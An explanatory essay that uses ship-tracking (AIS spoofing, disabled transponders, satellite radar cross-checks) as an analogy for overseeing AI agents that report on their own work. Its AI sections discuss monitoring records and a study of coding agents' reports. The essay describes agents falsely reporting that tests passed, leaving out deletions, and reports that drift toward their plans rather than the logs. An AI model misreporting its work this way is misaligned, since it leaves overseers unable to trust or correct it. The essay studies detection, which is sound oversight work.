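# What ship tracking teaches about checking AI agents that report on themselves

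## How ships and AI agents report on themselves

Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Port authorities, fisheries inspectors and sanctions officers rely on these broadcasts, but a crew that wants to mislead them can switch the transmitter off or send false data. AI agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Checking their work poses a similar problem, because much of what overseers know about it comes from text the agents wrote themselves. People who monitor shipping have spent about two decades learning to check AIS broadcasts against evidence that the crew does not control. How far their methods apply to AI agents is an open question.

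The comparison between ships and AI agents is an analogy. Events at sea are not evidence of how an AI model behaves, so each step of the comparison needs its own support from studies of AI systems before anyone relies on it.

### What a ship broadcasts

Engineers developed AIS in the 1990s to prevent collisions between ships in line of sight of one another, according to the IMCS Network, an association of fisheries enforcement agencies. In 2000 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, made the equipment compulsory, with full effect by the end of 2004. The requirement covers ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic ones, and passenger ships of any size, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*. Crews must keep AIS running at all times, except where international agreements, rules or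 standards protect navigational information. In May 2026 the IMO adopted amendments that keep this duty and let ships carry a successor system instead of AIS (*Resolution MSC.583(111)*, 2026). The amendments are due to take effect in January 2028.

Fishing vessels are mostly exempt from the requirement. The treaty that sets it, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, lets each country decide how far the equipment rules apply to its fishing fleet (IMO, *SOLAS Chapter V*).

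An AIS unit transmits on two VHF radio channels. Its fixed data are the ship's name, call sign, dimensions and two identity numbers. The Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI) is a nine-digit radio identity, while the IMO number stays with the ship permanently, even if its name or flag changes. Satellite navigation and other sensors automatically supply the ship's changing position, speed, course and heading. The crew types in the rest, such as the destination and the draught (how deep the ship sits in the water). Under the current technical standard, IMO's *Resolution MSC.570(109)* (2024), a ship at anchor reports its position every three minutes, a ship moving steadily at up to 14 knots reports every 12 seconds, and a fast ship reports every two seconds while turning.

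Each position report is 168 bits long. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) lists the report's main fields. Two of them, an accuracy flag and a flag for integrity monitoring in the receiver, describe the quality of the position. Both come from the same ship as the position, so a reader who doubts the coordinates has little reason to trust the flags.

A ship can't control who receives its AIS signal. Nearby ships and shore stations pick it up, and so can satellites in low orbit, which is how companies came to collect and sell ship positions worldwide. In December 2004 the IMO condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a risk to ships and ports, but publication continued. The signal was meant for nearby ships, whose officers could check it by looking out of the window or at a radar screen, but it came to be used by people thousands of kilometres away who had no such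 way to check it.

Nothing in the message proves its content to those distant readers. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) points out that the MMSI, the ship's identifying number, is a writable field in a message without authentication. Anyone with an AIS set or an off-the-shelf programmable radio can transmit under any ship's number. Crews can also change their own ship's number by hand, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. The reported position can be false too, because civilian GPS signals typically carry neither encryption nor proof of origin. The ship's receiver computes a position from whatever signals reach the antenna, the AIS unit broadcasts it, and data companies aggregate the broadcasts, each stage relying on the output of the one before. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026)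 describes its own data as showing where vessels report themselves to be, which may differ from where they are.

The IMO has responded so far by making tracking equipment harder to tamper with. For equipment installed from 2029, its standard calls for a mechanism that detects disabling and prevents unauthorised changes to the data, and only a manufacturer's authorised agent should be able to change the IMO number. This may stop much casual tampering, but it doesn't prevent false satellite signals from reaching the antenna or a second radio from transmitting in the ship's name.

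### The tracker that reports to the authorities

Fisheries authorities use a different tracker, the vessel monitoring system (VMS), which governments require fishing vessels to carry and which sends positions straight to a national monitoring centre. The United States has the largest national VMS fleet, more than 4,000 vessels according to NOAA Fisheries' *What is the vessel monitoring system?*, and prosecutors there use the data as evidence. Boats with a permit for reef fish in the Gulf must transmit at least once an hour, even when they are not under way, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Regional Vessel Monitoring Information*. The positions are accurate to about 100 metres, and federal law keeps them confidential, according to NOAA Fisheries' policy on releasing the data (2023).

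By contrast, vessels can generally turn off AIS without penalty, according to *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern* from Global Fishing Watch, which maps fishing activity from tracking data. This is more accurate for fishing boats, most of which are exempt from the IMO's requirement to keep AIS on, than for tankers subject to it.

European rules show what an authority with enough power can do when a ship stops reporting. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since 10 January 2026, the master of an EU fishing vessel whose tracker fails must send positions by some other means at least every four hours. The monitoring centre must store these manual positions so that they can be distinguished from automatic ones. After 12 hours without data, the centre must notify the master or operator. If that happens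 more than three times in a calendar year, the flag state must have the device thoroughly checked and investigate whether someone has tampered with it. After a failure, the vessel may not leave port until the authorities confirm that the tracker works, with some exceptions for repairs.

A VMS unit sits aboard the vessel it tracks, so in one sense it is also a form of self-reporting. But the master cannot edit a position once it has reached shore, and a break in transmission triggers a procedure.

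### Three ways to mislead, and why crews do it

The crudest method is disabling, in which someone aboard switches off AIS and leaves a gap in the ship's track. Global Fishing Watch and its research partners found that fishing vessels are more likely to do this near the borders of other countries' waters.

In position falsification, a ship keeps transmitting but reports a false location. An analyst told Scientific American that, in the weeks before US forces seized it, one tanker broadcast a position off Guyana while satellite images showed it near Venezuela (*How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear*).

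A ship can also report its true position under a false identity. In June 2026 the tanker *Rich Starry*, which is under US sanctions, repeatedly sailed through the Strait of Hormuz under the IMO number of a Norwegian tanker that a yard in India had dismantled the year before. Norway's public broadcaster uncovered the case, which Teige recounts in *Iran-Linked Tanker Used a Norwegian Ship's ID*. The trade calls such ships zombie vessels. The National (2026) reported that port inspectors, insurers and sanctions-screening systems look ships up by IMO number, so a ship using a clean number passes automated checks that would otherwise flag it. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) counted 46 scrapped tankers' numbers in active use, up from 19 a year earlier.

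Plenty of crews have a lawful reason to stop broadcasting their position. Some rules allow it in waters with many pirates. Fishing crews also do it to keep a good spot from competitors. The Global Fishing Watch analysis supports this, finding that disabling, especially by trawlers, was correlated with the concentration of chlorophyll in the water, a sign of rich fishing. Other crews are hiding fishing without a licence, transfers of catch at sea or cargoes of oil under sanctions. A crew can have more than one reason to hide its position. On 27 August the Russian-flagged tanker *Pirop* appeared near the Bosporus and, at the same moment, about 800 kilometres away. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), which relays a Korean news report, analysts see such tricks as a defence against Ukrainian drones as well as a way to evade Western sanctions.

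### The records an AI agent leaves

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text one fragment at a time. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results, which the model uses to decide on its next step. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a fault in its invoicing program and make sure the tests pass. The model writes some notes about where the fault may be, then writes a command to run the tests and gets back three failures. It edits a file, runs the tests again, and continues in this way for perhaps forty steps. Then it sends a message saying that it has repaired the fault and that all tests pass.

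That final message is the work report, the agent's own account of what it did and found. The notes along the way are the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The surrounding software keeps a tool log of every command the agent ran and every result it received. The invoicing program is also a kind of record, since anyone with access can open it and run the tests. The internal activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes while it produces each fragment of text, and people with access to the model's inner workings can save them and try to interpret them.

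In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, names four places where overseers can look: a model's activations, its chain of thought, its external actions and, where several agents work together, the messages between them.

An agent's message that "all tests pass" is false if the last test run in the tool log shows a failure, but someone who reads only the message cannot tell. So it matters who produces each record and who could change it afterwards.

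| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | Nearest maritime counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work report | The model | The model, until it sends the message; for a saved file, anyone with write access | AIS broadcast |
| Reasoning trace | The model | The model as it writes; the developer, through training; the provider, which may show readers only a summary | None close |
| Tool log | The software around the model | Whoever runs that software, and the agent too if its permissions reach the log | VMS positions stored ashore |
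| State of files and systems | The agent and anyone else with access | The same people | The ship's real position and cargo |
| Internal activations | Nobody composes them; they arise as the model computes | The developer, through training; the agent has no command that edits them | Quirks of the ship's radio transmitter |

The last row compares the marks a transmitter leaves on its signal with a model's activations. Small imperfections in a transmitter's electronics mark every burst it sends. Abdul Razak and colleagues use these marks to tell transmitters apart, because a sender cannot remove them by rewriting the message. Activations similarly accompany a model's text, and the model cannot choose them freely by writing something different. The similarity may not go much further, because the marks identify a piece of hardware, while researchers want activations to show something far more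 complicated, such as whether the model represents its own statement as false.

An independent record is evidence about an agent's conduct that the agent neither writes nor can alter. A tool log meets that description only if the operator stores it out of the agent's reach. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that holds the log could edit it. The state of the invoicing program is an unusual case because the agent's job is to change it. But to make the tests pass, the agent has to either repair the program or interfere with the tests, and an inspector can find either change.

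The reasoning trace has a history a little like that of AIS. Engineers built both for other purposes, and people later came to depend on them for oversight. Developers first had models write out intermediate steps because this improved the answers, and overseers only later started reading those steps for signs of trouble.

### What counts as strategic misreporting

Strategic misreporting is giving a false report, or withholding a report, because of how the reporter expects the reader to react. The reporter must have had the correct information. One way to test for this is to ask whether, given the same facts, the reporter would have reported differently to another reader or to one who was certain to check. If so, the misreporting was strategic.

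This covers some innocent conduct. A captain who switches off AIS to avoid pirates withholds the ship's position because pirates could use it. An agent told to leave customers' personal details out of its summary also withholds information because of who will read it. Neither is a failure of oversight. The problem arises when a false report is meant to mislead the overseer.

AI agents present a harder borderline case. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that a grader approves of. If graders often can't check whether a model ran its tests, the model may pick up a habit of reporting success. The habit would have arisen because graders approved of such reports, but the model may not be responding to any particular reader when it writes one. It seems safest to call such a report false, and to call it strategic only once there is evidence that it changes with the audience or with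 how likely it is to be checked.

Three other things produce reports that look the same from outside, and one is plain error. *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a proposal to the IMO from European states and shipping bodies, reports that only 37% of 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam had the port's standard code in the destination field. The others used more than 30 different identifiers. It is hard to see what anyone would gain by entering a nonstandard one. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it misreads a test result or checks the wrong file.

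Reports can also leave things out unintentionally. Satellites miss some AIS messages and receivers on land have a limited range, so a ship with a working transmitter can disappear from the data for hours or days. Similarly, an agent that has to describe forty steps in ten lines will leave most of them out, and one of the omitted steps may matter.

The third is false data from somebody else, which can make an honest reporter broadcast a falsehood. A transmitter on shore can overpower genuine GPS signals, so that every ship in the area computes a wrong position and broadcasts it. Raymaker and colleagues reserve the term "self-spoofing" for cases in which the onboard GPS works correctly and someone falsifies the AIS message. For an agent, the equivalent of GPS interference might be a broken testing tool that always reports "pass", or a web page where someone has planted false information for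 agents to find.

A reader can seldom tell from the report alone which of these occurred. Winkel and colleagues, who search AIS data for signs of GPS interference, stress that no one can determine from such data alone who or what caused a false position.

### Positions are visible, reasons are not

Investigators tracking ships have a great advantage because a ship's position is a physical fact and leaves traces that don't depend on the crew. Satellite radar detects ships through cloud and darkness, whether or not they broadcast. If radar finds a tanker in one place while AIS puts it in another, investigators trust the radar.

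Part of an agent's work can be checked in the same way. A well-kept log, for example, will show whether the tests ran. But overseers also want to know why an agent did what it did, and they have no equivalent of radar for that. The AI Security Institute observes that monitoring actions reveals what a model does but not how it reasons. The experts it consulted disagreed about whether such monitoring, together with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious actions, would be enough to prevent harm. Two records do bear on an agent's reasons, but the model writes one of them itself (the reasoning trace), and researchers can only partly interpret the other (the model's activations).

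Radar does not show a captain's motives. Investigators infer them from the cargo, the owner and the sanctions list, but often they don't need to know them, since a boat that fishes in closed waters has broken the rule whatever its captain was thinking. Overseers of AI agents need to know the reason for a false report more often, because it helps predict what the agent will do in its next job, which nobody may check. If two agents both wrote "all tests pass" after a failed run, one by mistake and the other because it expected nobody to look, they would leave the same message and the same tool log but need different repairs.

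## When a missing report is suspicious

A gap in a ship's AIS track may mean that the crew switched off the transmitter, or only that no receiver picked up its signal. So investigators first have to estimate how often receivers would pick up a ship in the same place that kept its transmitter on. A twelve-hour gap needs an explanation if they would normally pick up such a ship every few minutes, but not if they would normally do so only twice a day. Before analysing any gaps, Global Fishing Watch estimates how often a vessel's signal should arrive.

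In *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies*, Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) trace gaps to three causes: so many ships in one area that their messages interfere with each other, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and deliberate disabling. They estimated reception by checking whether messages from nearby vessels were getting through. If they were, a ship's silence is more suspicious. Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* that confidence in such an estimate starts very low and builds over time, so the method suits analysis after the event better than live patrols.

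Bernabé and colleagues use the ship's own history instead. They worked from about four billion messages that Norwegian satellites collected in 2020. They trained a model to read a ship's last 25 or so messages and predict whether another will arrive within ten minutes. If the model predicts a message and none arrives, the system raises an alert. The training needs no hand-labelled examples, because the record shows whether the next message came. But some silences in that record were presumably deliberate, and in places where crews often switch off their transponders, the model may learn to treat silence as normal.

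### Sorting deliberate gaps from the rest

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) published the first global count of deliberate gaps in AIS reports from commercial fishing vessels in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, the study behind the Global Fishing Watch findings on borders and rich fishing grounds. They started with 3.7 billion AIS messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. They excluded the gaps they had least hope of classifying, then looked for deliberate ones among the rest.

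The researchers kept only AIS gaps of at least 12 hours. Global Fishing Watch's *Gaps*, the technical notes to the dataset, explains that a typical AIS satellite takes roughly that long to cover the same spot again. Over shorter periods, the number of satellites overhead varies so much that a gap may only mean that none was there to receive the signal. The researchers also kept only gaps more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Closer to shore, crowded shipping garbles the signals that satellites receive, and boats pass in and out of range of shore stations. Finally, they kept only gaps in areas where satellites receive, on average, more than ten positions a day from each vessel.

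These filters leave out a boat that goes dark for only eleven hours, or one that goes dark only 30 miles from shore. Global Fishing Watch acknowledges that the distance rule makes the data of little use around most marine protected areas, which tend to lie near the coast.

The expected number of messages matters because an honest vessel can go unheard by chance. In an area with ten received positions a day, an honest vessel should be heard about five times in 12 hours. If each reception were independent of the others, the chance of hearing nothing in 12 hours would be e⁻⁵, or about one in 150. A fleet of 5,000 honest vessels has 10,000 of these 12-hour periods every day, so more than 60 would go by without a message. Real receptions cluster as satellites pass, so the true number would probably be higher.

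Welch and colleagues therefore added a rule that satellites must have received at least 14 positions from the vessel itself in the 12 hours before the gap began. A boat that meets this test had a working transmitter, and receivers could pick up its signal, until shortly before the gap. On the same simplified arithmetic, if reception had continued at that rate, the chance of receiving nothing for 12 hours would be below one in a million. Most likely, something changed, such as the transmitter breaking down, the boat moving into worse coverage or someone switching the transmitter off.

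They chose the number 14 by testing a series of thresholds, over several intervals before the gap, against a labelled set of gaps built from the data of exactEarth, a separate satellite company. The version they chose had a precision of 0.86, meaning 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate according to the labels. Its false-positive rate was 3.72%, so it wrongly flagged about one in 27 of the gaps that weren't deliberate. Its F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall but weights precision more, was 0.739.

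The main article gives no figure for recall, the share of deliberate gaps that the rule catches, but the other scores imply one. The formula is:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

An F0.5 score of 0.739 and precision of 0.86 imply recall of about 0.47, so the rule misses slightly more than half of the deliberate gaps, even among those that pass the filters. This follows from the choice of F0.5, which favours rules that rarely flag innocent boats over rules that catch every deliberate gap. All these scores also depend on the labels being right, and outsiders have little to compare them with because, as Bernabé and colleagues note, no shared labelled datasets of deliberate AIS shutdowns exist.

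In the full data, the rule picked out 55,368 gaps by 5,269 vessels under 101 flags. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one such gap. The gaps hid up to 4.9 million hours of activity, or 6% of the total. When the team capped gaps at two weeks, the figure fell to about 3%, so much of the hidden time comes from gaps longer than that.

### How many alarms are right

The precision of 0.86 holds for the test set but can't be assumed for other waters, because precision depends on the share of gaps that are deliberate. The table applies the rule's recall (0.47) and false-positive rate (3.72%) to 1,000 gaps under three assumptions about that share. The results are illustrations, not findings about any real sea.

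| Share of gaps that are deliberate | Deliberate gaps flagged | Innocent gaps flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 of 50 | 35 of 950 | about 40% |
| 15% | 71 of 150 | 32 of 850 | about 69% |
| 30% | 142 of 300 | 26 of 700 | about 84% |

The published scores are consistent with each other only if about a third of the gaps in the test set were deliberate. An authority that uses the rule where a smaller share of gaps are deliberate should expect a precision below 0.86. In waters where 5% of gaps are deliberate, most of the gaps the rule flags would be false alarms, even with the same error rates.

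Nobody knows the real share with much confidence. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) attributes 11 to 16% of the fishing activity hidden by gaps to deliberate disabling, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. This is a share of hidden activity, not of gaps, so it can't go straight into the table. The paper also draws on the 2022 dataset, so it is a poor independent check on the 2022 rule. Still, it suggests that when a fishing boat disappears from the data in that region, the cause is usually not deliberate disabling.

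An alarm is still useful. It multiplies the odds that a gap was deliberate by about 13, which is the recall divided by the false-positive rate. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. It only cuts the odds roughly in half, because the rule misses so many deliberate gaps. A 40% chance is a reasonable basis for looking up a second record, but it would be hard to justify a prosecution with it. Global Fishing Watch warns that the filters are not perfect.

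### The rise in Baltic gaps

Journalists have used the same organisation's data, with looser thresholds, to count gaps in the Baltic. heise online's *Russian shadow fleet* describes the investigation, by the German broadcasters NDR and WDR, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and foreign partners. It covered almost 1,400 ships that Western security authorities link to Russia, including tankers that allegedly carry oil in breach of sanctions. The journalists counted every gap from January 2020 to September 2025 that lasted more than eight hours or covered more than 200 kilometres. In the Baltic, the number rose from a few hundred in 2022 to several thousand a year.

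The filters for fishing boats would exclude many of these gaps. An eight-hour gap is shorter than the twelve-hour minimum, and most of the Baltic lies within 50 nautical miles of a coast. The gaps were especially common near Kaliningrad and St Petersburg, according to Fakti's *Ships from Russia's shadowy fleet* (2025), a Bulgarian retelling of German television's report on the same data. The gulf that leads to St Petersburg is so narrow that every ship in it is within 50 nautical miles of land. One 24-year-old tanker under EU sanctions was not heard from for nearly 22 hours in September 2025. Even in that case, according to Fakti, it is unclear whether the crew switched off the equipment or it failed.

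The size of the rise is also uncertain. In one place, Fakti reports a doubling between 2022 and the start of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from hundreds to thousands. Both figures are based on counts, which would also go up if the same ships made more Baltic voyages.

The comparison with other ships seems to be stronger evidence. According to heise online, the Russia-linked ships had long gaps six times as often as ships from various European countries. If both groups sailed the same waters, poor reception should have affected them about equally, so the European ships give a rough measure of how often gaps occur when crews aren't hiding. Older equipment might explain part of the difference. Experts cited by heise online accept that bad weather and satellite coverage cause some gaps but say they can't account for the increase since 2022. Many of these crews are therefore probably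 switching off their tracking signals on purpose, although the data would not show which gaps were deliberate.

### Where fishing crews go dark

A correct alarm shows that someone switched off the transmitter, but not why. To look for reasons, Welch and colleagues divided the sea into grid squares and compared squares where at least one vessel had done this with squares where vessels fished and none had. They used boosted regression trees, a machine-learning method, to find which of eight features of a square best distinguished the two groups.

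Across all types of fishing, the best predictor of disabling was refrigerated cargo ships loitering nearby, which accounted for 49% of the model's predictive weight. Their presence suggests transshipment, the transfer of catch from one ship to another at sea. Disabling also peaked about 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing waters end. More than 96% of the cases near such a boundary were next to a foreign country's waters. Disabling was also twice as likely around disputed waters as expected from the amount of fishing there.

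Other patterns were more innocent. Trawlers showed the strongest link with rich fishing grounds. Chlorophyll, a sign of such grounds, accounted for half of the predictive weight for these boats. Tuna boats that use large encircling nets tended to stop reporting their positions near reported pirate attacks, off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea.

These are correlations between places and gaps, and ships can have different motives for switching off their AIS in the same place. Individual cases show how much those motives differ. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the Argentine coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally. Another vessel switched off its AIS but left a transmitter running on its fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship. The vessel's flag state confirmed that the two had transferred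 catch, which both had permission to do.

Off Alaska, American trawlers appear to have been the ones disabling AIS. The area was one of the study's four hot spots and accounted for about 3% of the hours hidden by disabling worldwide. The fishery is among the most closely managed in the world. Its trawlers also carry VMS, a government tracker that they may not legally switch off and that competitors can't receive, so US authorities could still follow boats that had vanished from AIS. Welch and colleagues conclude that the crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from one another.

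So the regulator could still track a boat that its rivals could not. Someone who saw only the AIS data might have listed both Alaska and the waters off Argentina as places of likely illegal fishing. Off Argentina, though, the vessels come mostly from distant countries, and local authorities are unlikely to have access to their VMS data. Whether a gap damages oversight depends on whether the overseer has another record.

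### What AI agents leave out

AI agents usually send a report when they finish, so the omissions that matter are in the report. An agent may have deleted a file, skipped a test or seen an error without mentioning it. Whether the omission is suspicious again depends on how often an honest agent would have mentioned the event, and the best available figures suggest that agents mention very little.

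Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and used a language model to split the report into separate claims. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or command to entries in the tool log, and the model handled most of the others in a second pass.

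The paper's omission score is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average. In another test, a model used only the report to reconstruct how many actions of each type the agent had taken. It scored 0.202, where 1 is a perfect match.

The omission rate of 0.906 does not measure concealment. The typical session had 59 actions, the typical report made four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action, so even an honest report of that length would have an omission rate of at least 93%. A truthful sentence such as "I updated all twelve invoice templates" counts as reporting one edit and omitting eleven. The score also gives opening a file the same weight as wiping a directory. Only 1,148 of the logged actions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for commands that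 are hard to undo, and the omission rate for those would be much more useful to an overseer than the average.

High omission was also nearly useless as a sign of trouble. Omission was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The difference is statistically significant but too small to help a reader pick out those sessions. Omission is so common across sessions that one more instance means almost nothing, just as one more gap in a ship's signal means almost nothing where reception is poor.

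When an agent kept to the plan it had stated beforehand, its report tended to match what it did, but when it departed from the plan, its report looked more like the plan than the log. This effect was stronger the further the agent strayed (a correlation of 0.55 over 2,327 sessions), and it held after controlling for the length of the plan, log and report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that this does not show intent. A model that relies on its earlier plan when it writes a summary would produce the same pattern as one that covers up a change of course. Still, the pattern suggests that a reader should check the log most closely when an agent has departed from its plan.

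The researchers checked both measurement steps that relied on a model's reading, and one of them failed. Plan extraction did well enough, with 81% of the extracted steps present in the text. But when a person judged 99 claims against the logs, the model's judgments matched only 56% of the time. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, while the person marked 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions about how many claims were false. They argue that the omission score is still usable, because a lenient matcher credits the report with too many actions and so makes omission look too low. Leniency does have that effect, but each claim can be matched to only one action, which pushes the score up. The measurements are also limited because all the sessions involve coding, 83% of them come from Claude Code, and the extraction model is from the same family as most of the agents.

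If the tool log shows no test run, there almost certainly wasn't one, because a run would have left an entry unless some other command started it indirectly. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but every command it had run was a text search through the test files. The missing entry was strong evidence that the tests hadn't run.

### How often an honest report would mention it

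For AI agents, the counterpart of reception quality is the probability that an honest report would mention the item. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 100 deletes a file it shouldn't have and conceals it, while the other 99 delete a file for good reasons. If honest agents mention a deletion only 9% of the time, the average rate for all actions in the coding sessions, then a report that omits the deletion raises the probability of concealment from 1% to 1.1%. If honest agents mention it 98% of the time, the same omission raises the probability to about 34%.

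The 9% figure is surely too low for deletions, because an honest agent would mention a deletion more readily than a file it opened. Overseers would need a separate figure for each kind of event. They could measure one by giving agents tasks in which the event is certain to happen and there is no reason to hide it, then counting how often the reports include it. Taking the figure from ordinary reports is easier but has the same weakness as Bernabé and colleagues' training data, since any habit of concealment is already in the baseline. Comparing an agent with its peers, as Ford and colleagues do with ships, may not help much. Ten copies of one model are likely to leave out the same things, while neighbouring ships have different crews.

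Another approach is to raise the honest rate by requiring a set report format. An operator could require every work report to list the files deleted, the tests run and their results, the tests skipped and the errors left unresolved, with "none" written where there is nothing to report. For a review of many files, it could require a line for each file. The surrounding software can reject a report with a blank field. The hourly VMS rule for reef-fish boats works in much the same way, since it rules out having nothing to report as an explanation for a boat's silence.

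With this format, a dishonest agent also has to write "none" rather than just leave the deletion out, and someone can check that false statement against the tool log. Software can fill in some fields, such as the list of commands, directly from the log, so the operator doesn't need to ask the agent for them.

We can only guess how much a format would raise the honest rate, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observed reports as agents wrote them and did not test alternatives. An agent might fill in the fields by rote, and then a "none" would mean little. A form also covers only what its designer thought to ask. Omitting anything else remains weak evidence, and perhaps becomes weaker, because an honest agent may assume the form lists everything the reader wants to know.

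## Checking ships' reported positions against satellite images

A ship that broadcasts false positions leaves no gap in its track, so searching for gaps won't find it. Investigators need a second observation of the same stretch of sea at the same moment. Satellite radar is usually the best source, but its images show only unlabeled bright spots, so someone has to work out which spot belongs to which broadcast.

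### Pairing radar detections with broadcasts

*Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) sets out the matching method that Global Fishing Watch now uses, and tests it on 24 images of areas in the Indian and Pacific Oceans where boats fish for tuna with long lines of hooks. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) applies an improved version to coastal waters around the world.

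The software starts by finding ships in the image. A metal hull reflects much more of the radar signal back to the satellite than open water does. The software flags any pixel that is brighter than the average of the surrounding sea by a set number of standard deviations, so a ship must appear brighter to be flagged where the sea is rough. In the worldwide study, a neural network then removed false detections and estimated each ship's length, with a typical error of about 22 metres.

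Next, the software works out where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite took the image. The nearest AIS position may be minutes or hours old, and ships turn, so extending the last known course in a straight line works badly. Kroodsma and colleagues used a year of AIS data, about ten billion positions, to learn how ships move. For example, they took every case in which a tug travelling at 10 knots sent another position ten minutes later, and plotted where it was relative to a straight course. This gave them a map of how likely such a tug is to be at each nearby point after ten minutes. They made 1,296 of these maps, for six kinds of vessel, six speeds and 36 time intervals. When they had positions from both before and after the image, they combined the two maps.

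The last step is to pair ships with spots. Each possible pair gets a score based on how likely the ship was to be at that point. Paolo and colleagues also multiply in the chance that radar would detect a ship of that size, and a factor for how well the two lengths agree, so that the software rarely pairs a fishing boat with a spot the size of a tanker. The software accepts the best-scoring pair, removes both members from the list, moves on to the next best, and stops when the scores become too low. Kroodsma and colleagues give a rule for when to accept a pair:

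*p*ᵥ × *p*_d > *d* × *p*_d + *p*_f

Here *p*ᵥ is the probability, per square kilometre, that the broadcasting ship was at the detected position, and *p*_d is the probability that radar would detect it. On the right, *d* is the number of non-broadcasting ships per square kilometre, and *p*_f is the number of false detections per square kilometre. The software should accept the pair if the detection is more likely to be this ship than a non-broadcasting ship or a false detection. In waters with many non-broadcasting ships, it should require a closer match between the ship's reported track and the detection.

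Paolo and colleagues instead estimated that broadcasting ships should account for 17 million detections, and chose the cut-off that produced 17 million matches. This relies on the broadcast positions being true. False positions are presumably too rare to change a worldwide total much, but the method is better suited to counting ships that don't broadcast than to finding ships that broadcast false positions.

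A spot on the satellite radar image with no matching broadcast may be a ship with its transmitter off, a ship that never had one, a ship whose signal no receiver picked up, or a false detection. If a broadcast has no matching spot, the reported position may be false, or the radar may have missed the ship.

A broadcast with no matching radar detection often has an innocent explanation. The 24 images contained 493 detected vessels, of which 391 matched a broadcast and 102 did not. About a quarter of the broadcasting vessels didn't show up on radar, and 97% of those were under 60 metres long. Crews in these waters also fasten AIS beacons to their fishing lines, probably to find the lines again. About 900 such beacons were probably inside the images, compared with 203 ships. The radar, whose pixels were about 40 metres wide, detected none of the slow-moving beacons. Kroodsma and colleagues removed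 the beacons before matching; otherwise, they would have counted hundreds of them as ships.

### What radar misses

Whether a satellite detects a ship depends mostly on the ship's length. The worldwide study used the European Space Agency's pair of Sentinel-1 radar satellites, which resolve objects about 20 metres across. Paolo and colleagues estimate that their method detects more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. The rate falls steeply below 25 metres. To measure this, they took ships that had broadcast a position within two minutes of an image and counted how many appeared in it.

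Radar sometimes misses even large ships. In the tuna-fishing study, which used coarser images, it detected 42 of 46 ships longer than 62 metres. The researchers checked the other four by hand and concluded that they had almost surely been inside the images. Detection depends on the state of the sea, the angle of the radar beam, the hull material and the direction the ship is facing.

Crowding also lowers the detection rate. The software compares each pixel with its surroundings, and a neighbouring hull brightens those surroundings, so a ship stands out less. Paolo and colleagues found that detection worsens when ships are less than a kilometre apart, which is common in a busy anchorage.

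Often there is no image to check a reported position against. Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its path every 12 days, so the pair covered most coastal waters about every six days until one of them stopped working in December 2021. In Europe, they imaged any given place about every other day, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. They don't cover most of the open ocean at all. Because of these gaps, a crew can easily falsify its position for a day or two without a satellite imaging the area in that time.

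Some of the spots that radar shows on the water aren't ships. Radar misplaces moving objects, so a car travelling fast along a coastal road can appear more than a kilometre away, in the sea. Paolo and colleagues calculated where traffic on major roads would appear and discarded detections there, about 1% of the total. They also discarded everything within a kilometre of the shore and anything that stayed in the same place from image to image, such as an oil platform. That last filter also removes ships that lie at anchor for a long time, which can explain why a ship is missing from the results.

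### Ships that don't broadcast

Paolo and colleagues applied the method to images from 2017 to 2021, covering more than 15% of the ocean, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. About 63,300 vessels were in this area at any given moment, and a little under half were fishing. Public AIS data had no match for 72–76% of the industrial fishing vessels, or for 21–30% of the others, which were mostly transport and energy vessels.

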